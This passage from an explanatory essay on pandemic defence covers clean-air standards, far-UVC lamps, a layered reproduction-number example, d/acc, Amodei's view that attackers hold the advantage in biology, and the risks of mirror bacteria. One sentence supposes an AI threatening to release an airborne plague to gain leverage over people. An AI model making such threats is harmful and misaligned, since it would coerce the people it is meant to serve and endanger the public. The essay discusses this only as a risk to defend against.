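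An employer also has no financial reason to count the infections it prevents in workers' families and neighbours. They get much of the protection without paying for it, just as agents benefit when somebody else reports a software flaw. Governments could subsidise the protection or require it through building codes. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building should supply per person when the risk of infection is high. The standard is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Few buildings had far-UVC lamps by 2026.

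No single measure has to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of infections, early warnings prevent 30% of those that remain, and respirators prevent a quarter of the rest, the number falls to

3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.945,

and the outbreak shrinks. Without the cleaner air it would be about 1.6, and cases would keep growing. These effects are invented, and real ones would overlap. A disease as contagious as measles, where each person may infect 15 others, would require the measures to prevent more than 93% of infections between them.

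### Could defence gain the advantage?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the best-known general argument for spending on such measures in a 2023 essay. Under what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, people would speed up technologies that make defence easier rather than slow all technology down. He prefers technologies that work without an authority to decide who the good people are. Cleaner air fits this description well because it would make a pandemic weapon less effective without the surveillance that Bostrom thought might be necessary.

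The idea resembles differential technology development, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes as steering innovation so that defences against biological threats advance faster than the means of causing them. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* calls Buterin's agenda the most canonical version of the idea and notes that OpenAI started a programme, Rosalind Biodefense, explicitly to advance defensive acceleration.

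Amodei is less hopeful about defence in biology than in cybersecurity. He thinks attackers have an advantage because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. He supports better detection, air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines, but thinks "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". Until technology shifts the balance, he would rely mainly on prevention. AI companies would block dangerous answers, and governments would first require openness from them and later pass narrower laws. Anthropic's filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

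Amodei's argument is strong against defences that begin after an attack. Two equally capable AI systems might design a pathogen and its vaccine on the same day, but only the pathogen would spread on its own. The argument applies much less to defences already installed in buildings when the pathogen arrives. Esvelt agrees with Amodei that vaccines will probably be too slow, and concludes that people should prevent infection in other ways. They differ mainly over how much protection people can realistically install beforehand.

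Bengio and colleagues also report that offence seems to have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but they base this on a single study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (RAND, 2025), by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors. According to its subtitle, the study identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries", so it is better evidence for why attackers might have an advantage than for how large that advantage is. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little evidence about how well efforts to make society more resilient work against threats from AI.

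The attacker probably has the advantage today, because most of Esvelt's programme has not been built. But pandemics are also the case in which technology could most plausibly shift the balance towards defence. The equipment is reusable and works against many threats, and it would reduce ordinary illness even without an attack. It would also reduce the human fragility that worried Christiano, because an AI's threat to release an airborne plague would be weaker.

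These defences could make an attack more tempting if only some countries had them. A government whose buildings and workers were well protected would have less to fear from a disease spreading back to its own people, much as missile defence makes a nuclear first strike less dangerous for the attacker. Esvelt does not expect adequate defences for all of humanity in the near or medium term, and worries about attacks that would also strike the poor and vulnerable. Sharing the technology widely would reduce both problems, and unlike sharing an AI model, it would give an attacker almost nothing to use.

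### Mirror bacteria

Few of these defences would help much against mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. The molecules of all known life have a particular handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. Because immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, mirror bacteria might evade them and spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, urged in the journal *Science* that nobody build one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. According to the accompanying report, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades", and Amodei fears that a much stronger AI could shorten that time. Scientists have since met in several countries to discuss limits, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary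 worldwide moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how far the work should be allowed to go, because individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines and are not dangerous in the same way. Restraint should be easier here than in the race to build AI, since the work is difficult, few laboratories could attempt it, and a country that made the bacteria first would be in as much danger from them as everyone else.
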